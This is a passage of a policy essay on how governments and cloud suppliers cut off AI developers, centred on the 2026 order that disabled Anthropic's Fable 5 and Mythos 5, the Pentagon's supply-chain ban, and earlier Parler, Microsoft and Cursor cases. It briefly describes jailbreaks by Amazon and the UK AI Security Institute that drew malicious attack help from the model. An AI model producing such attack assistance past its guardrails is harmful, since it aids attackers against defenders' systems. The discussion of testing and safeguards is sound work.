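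In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't needed to approve it, according to S&P Global (2026).

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesman told reporters that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon doesn't discuss those conversations. According to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury secretary. The Financial Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, understood that Jassy had raised concerns about frontier models in general, not specifically about Anthropic. It is unclear whether Amazon tested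 Fable 5 on its own initiative or because officials had asked for its opinion.

When Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, published AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She wrote that the guardrails' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research, and that Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic strengthen them. She didn't mention any conversation with officials.

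Anthropic's evidence came from its own tests, but it named the other models, so outsiders could easily repeat the tests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

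Other evidence was more worrying. On the day of the launch, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak that produced malicious answers. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. If results like these worried the US government, it could have said so in its letter.

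The Commerce Department's testers had examined Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier, according to people close to the matter. So either the approval or the ban was probably a mistake, unless the government had learned something important in between. The published evidence suggests that the ban was the mistake, or at least that it was much broader than the problem required.

### How Anthropic got its models back

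Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they talked to officials almost every day. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline.

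By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often, and passed the requests it blocked to an older model. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide compute for its research. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as saying Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

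Anthropic hadn't broken a promise when the government acted, but it made several new ones to get the restrictions on its models lifted. The White House's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

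The people who depended on Fable 5 had no part in the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)) and said that losing the model threatened its existence. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that the order kept the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using it to defend their systems. Several European politicians concluded that their countries should depend less on American AI, as one would expect from customers whose supplier might cut them off.

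In this case Amazon reported the problem, the Commerce Department decided what to do, and Anthropic switched off its own models, so Amazon didn't have to suspend anything. Reporting a problem costs a supplier much less than suspending a customer, which the supplier in the earlier model wouldn't do. Anthropic still had to pay for its compute, and Amazon didn't need a special clause in their contract.

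Amazon reported the jailbreak even though it had something to lose. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and the order also removed Fable 5 from Amazon's own cloud marketplace. This is an encouraging sign that suppliers may report what they find even if they would never cut off a large customer. But Amazon also trains competing models, and the five or more other companies that called officials remain unnamed. No public evidence shows that any of these companies wanted to hurt a rival, though a company that did could exploit a system in which a few phone calls can remove a product within a day.

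The order restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic could have kept training its next model throughout the 19 days, so the order wouldn't have stopped a dangerous training run.

### The defence department's ban on Anthropic

Three and a half months earlier, the defence department had tried to cut Anthropic off from a much larger group of companies. The undisputed facts are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

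The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, because it thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such work and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with surveillance data. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another company's model.

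On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

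At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the department. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them stop renting machines to Anthropic and stop selling Claude in their marketplaces. Anthropic would have lost most of its compute and a large part of its revenue.

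The harm described by the District Court was much smaller. One partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Contractors began assessing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for a way to stop using it. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the ban stood. But the court didn't describe any cloud provider cutting off Anthropic's compute. In May SpaceX, another military contractor, rented an entire data centre to Anthropic.

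The law behind the designation lets the defence secretary exclude a company from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them through the company's products. He must first find that no less intrusive measure would work. The law doesn't let him ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The department wrote its justification, a four-page memo, only after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, the department claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the models once the department had installed them, and the government offered no contrary evidence.

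On 26 March, 27 days after the ban, Judge Rita Lin suspended it. In a separate case, an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to pause the supply-chain designation, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the law allowed. She also said the Pentagon remains free to buy its AI from another company. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

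With his ultimatum, Hegseth tried to make Anthropic abandon its own limits by threatening its business relationships, and the ban that followed was worded broadly enough to include its compute. It is less clear that the ban was meant to change the contract. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She also read its court filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the ban by accepting the terms on 27 February, because the department would still have worried about secret changes to the model. Anthropic did not give in to the pressure, most of which came through its customers.

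The case is still a warning for supplier enforcement. Anthropic got into trouble for refusing to relax a safety commitment, while people who want suppliers to cut off developers usually imagine a developer that has broken one. If the law had already given officials a quick way to order cloud providers to suspend a customer, they could have used it against Anthropic, which might have found it much harder to hold out for 27 days.

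Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Anthropic's restrictions were far weaker than a veto, since they existed only in the contract and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It also couldn't see how the department used Claude. A government may be much less willing to have suppliers enforce limits when it is the customer.

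### When the supplier decides alone

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's web hosting at the end of the following day. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence to Parler over several weeks, and that Parler couldn't comply with the acceptable-use policy in its contract. Google and Apple had already removed Parler's app from their stores, and Parler's chief executive said several other suppliers dropped it too.

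Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She thought the contract probably let Amazon suspend Parler immediately, and she saw almost no evidence of a conspiracy. Parler was offline for five weeks before it came back on 15 February, hosted by a smaller company.

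When Amazon suspended Parler, it found the violations, judged them and imposed the suspension without anyone else's approval. The case suggests that a cloud provider's ordinary suspension clause can survive an urgent court challenge. It is much weaker evidence of how a provider would treat a frontier developer, because Parler was a small customer and Amazon might have decided differently about one as big as Anthropic. Amazon could also read the offending posts because they were public, whereas a developer's test results usually aren't.

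Microsoft had more difficulty getting evidence of a customer's conduct in 2025. Its terms prohibit using its services for the mass surveillance of civilians. A review published in May found no evidence that customers had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, though the company admitted that it couldn't see everything they did. In August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud.

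Microsoft ordered a second review. The company examined its own business records, including financial statements and employees' messages, but not the unit's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. It found support for parts of the newspaper's account. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, while continuing its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

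This was a precise sanction based on the kind of evidence a cloud provider can lawfully collect, but it came 50 days after the newspaper report. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the story and had planned to transfer it to Amazon. If that is right, Microsoft enforced its rule without ending the surveillance. A developer with a saved copy of a half-trained model could similarly move it to another provider and continue training.

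Unlike the suppliers in those cases, OpenAI did not say that Cursor, a programming tool, had broken a rule. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI said that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought the company, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX trains Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to stop supplying Cursor. Cursor got 76 days' notice of the proposed date and could use other companies' models.

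Anthropic had given Windsurf, another programming tool, much less time. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was also short of compute. Neither decision is evidence about safety, but they show that AI companies will cut off a customer that joins a rival, so a developer that rents its machines from a rival has some reason to worry about losing access.

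### What would have made these cut-offs safer

| Case | Rule invoked | Who raised the problem | Who decided | Notice | Loss and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls | Amazon and other companies | Commerce Department | 90 minutes by phone, then an immediate order | Both models for all users. Fable 5 returned after 19 days |
| Defence department's ban, 2026 | Supply-chain law | The department itself | The president and defence secretary | Three days' ultimatum | Federal customers and some private ones. A judge suspended the ban after 27 days |
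| Parler, 2021 | Amazon's acceptable-use policy | Amazon | Amazon | About a day | The whole service. It returned elsewhere after five weeks |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft's terms on surveillance | Journalists | Microsoft | 50 days after the news report | Some storage and AI services. The unit reportedly moved its data |
| Cursor, 2026 | None about conduct | The sale to SpaceX was public | OpenAI | 76 days to the proposed date | Access to OpenAI's models, with other models available |

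The government cut Anthropic off quickly because hardly anyone had to check its reasons first. Microsoft checked more carefully, and its customer apparently had time to leave. A short emergency order that expires unless someone independent renews it would have helped in both cases. The order against Fable 5 ran for 18 days. If it had been limited to ten, like the emergency suspension suggested earlier for a new law, the government would have had to persuade a judge by 22 June or let the model return. Microsoft could have frozen the disputed files for a few days at the start of its second review, if its contract allowed it. A supplier investigating a training run would also need to stop the developer from moving the saved copy, but the sample contract only provides for a penalty afterwards.

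The order against Anthropic was also too broad. Officials said they feared foreign military intelligence, but the people who lost access included British researchers and American programmers. The government took two weeks to exempt around 100 organisations that it could probably have listed in the first letter. Under the sample contract, hospitals and other essential users would have had 30 days to switch before a full suspension. A developer that knew more about its customers could also have kept serving most of them, though checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would be a large intrusion to prevent a rare emergency.

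The government singled out Anthropic even though, according to the company's tests, competitors' models could do the same things. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. That is a reason to watch Mythos more closely, but it doesn't explain a ban over a jailbreak that revealed nothing special about the model. A common standard would make such decisions easier to compare. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting one that scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

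By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on how much it adds to existing tools but perhaps high on ease of use, since it consisted mostly of asking the model to fix some code. Someone would still have to decide how to combine the scores, and the companies drafting the standard have a stake in that decision.

Before anyone acted, a panel with Amazon's report could have spent a day or two checking for an error by trying the same prompts on several other public models, as Anthropic did. Suppliers can also miss a real problem. Microsoft's May review didn't find what journalists later learned from people who knew about the system, so a supplier or panel should be able to reopen a case when an outsider brings new information.

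The defence department's ban is harder to guard against, because the officials ignored limits already in the law. A statute could say that a supplier may cut off a developer only for breaking its own published commitment, never for refusing to loosen one. Hegseth might have ignored that too, but the wording would have made it easier for the cloud providers to refuse. Their contracts could also require them to keep serving a developer until they receive a formal written order from a named authority, rather than a social media post. The developer would then have time to reach a judge before losing its compute, instead of 27 days afterwards.

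A supplier acting for purely commercial reasons can drop a customer without accusing it of anything, if the contract allows. Outside panels and rules of evidence would therefore not have helped Cursor, but a long contract that its supplier couldn't easily exit might have.
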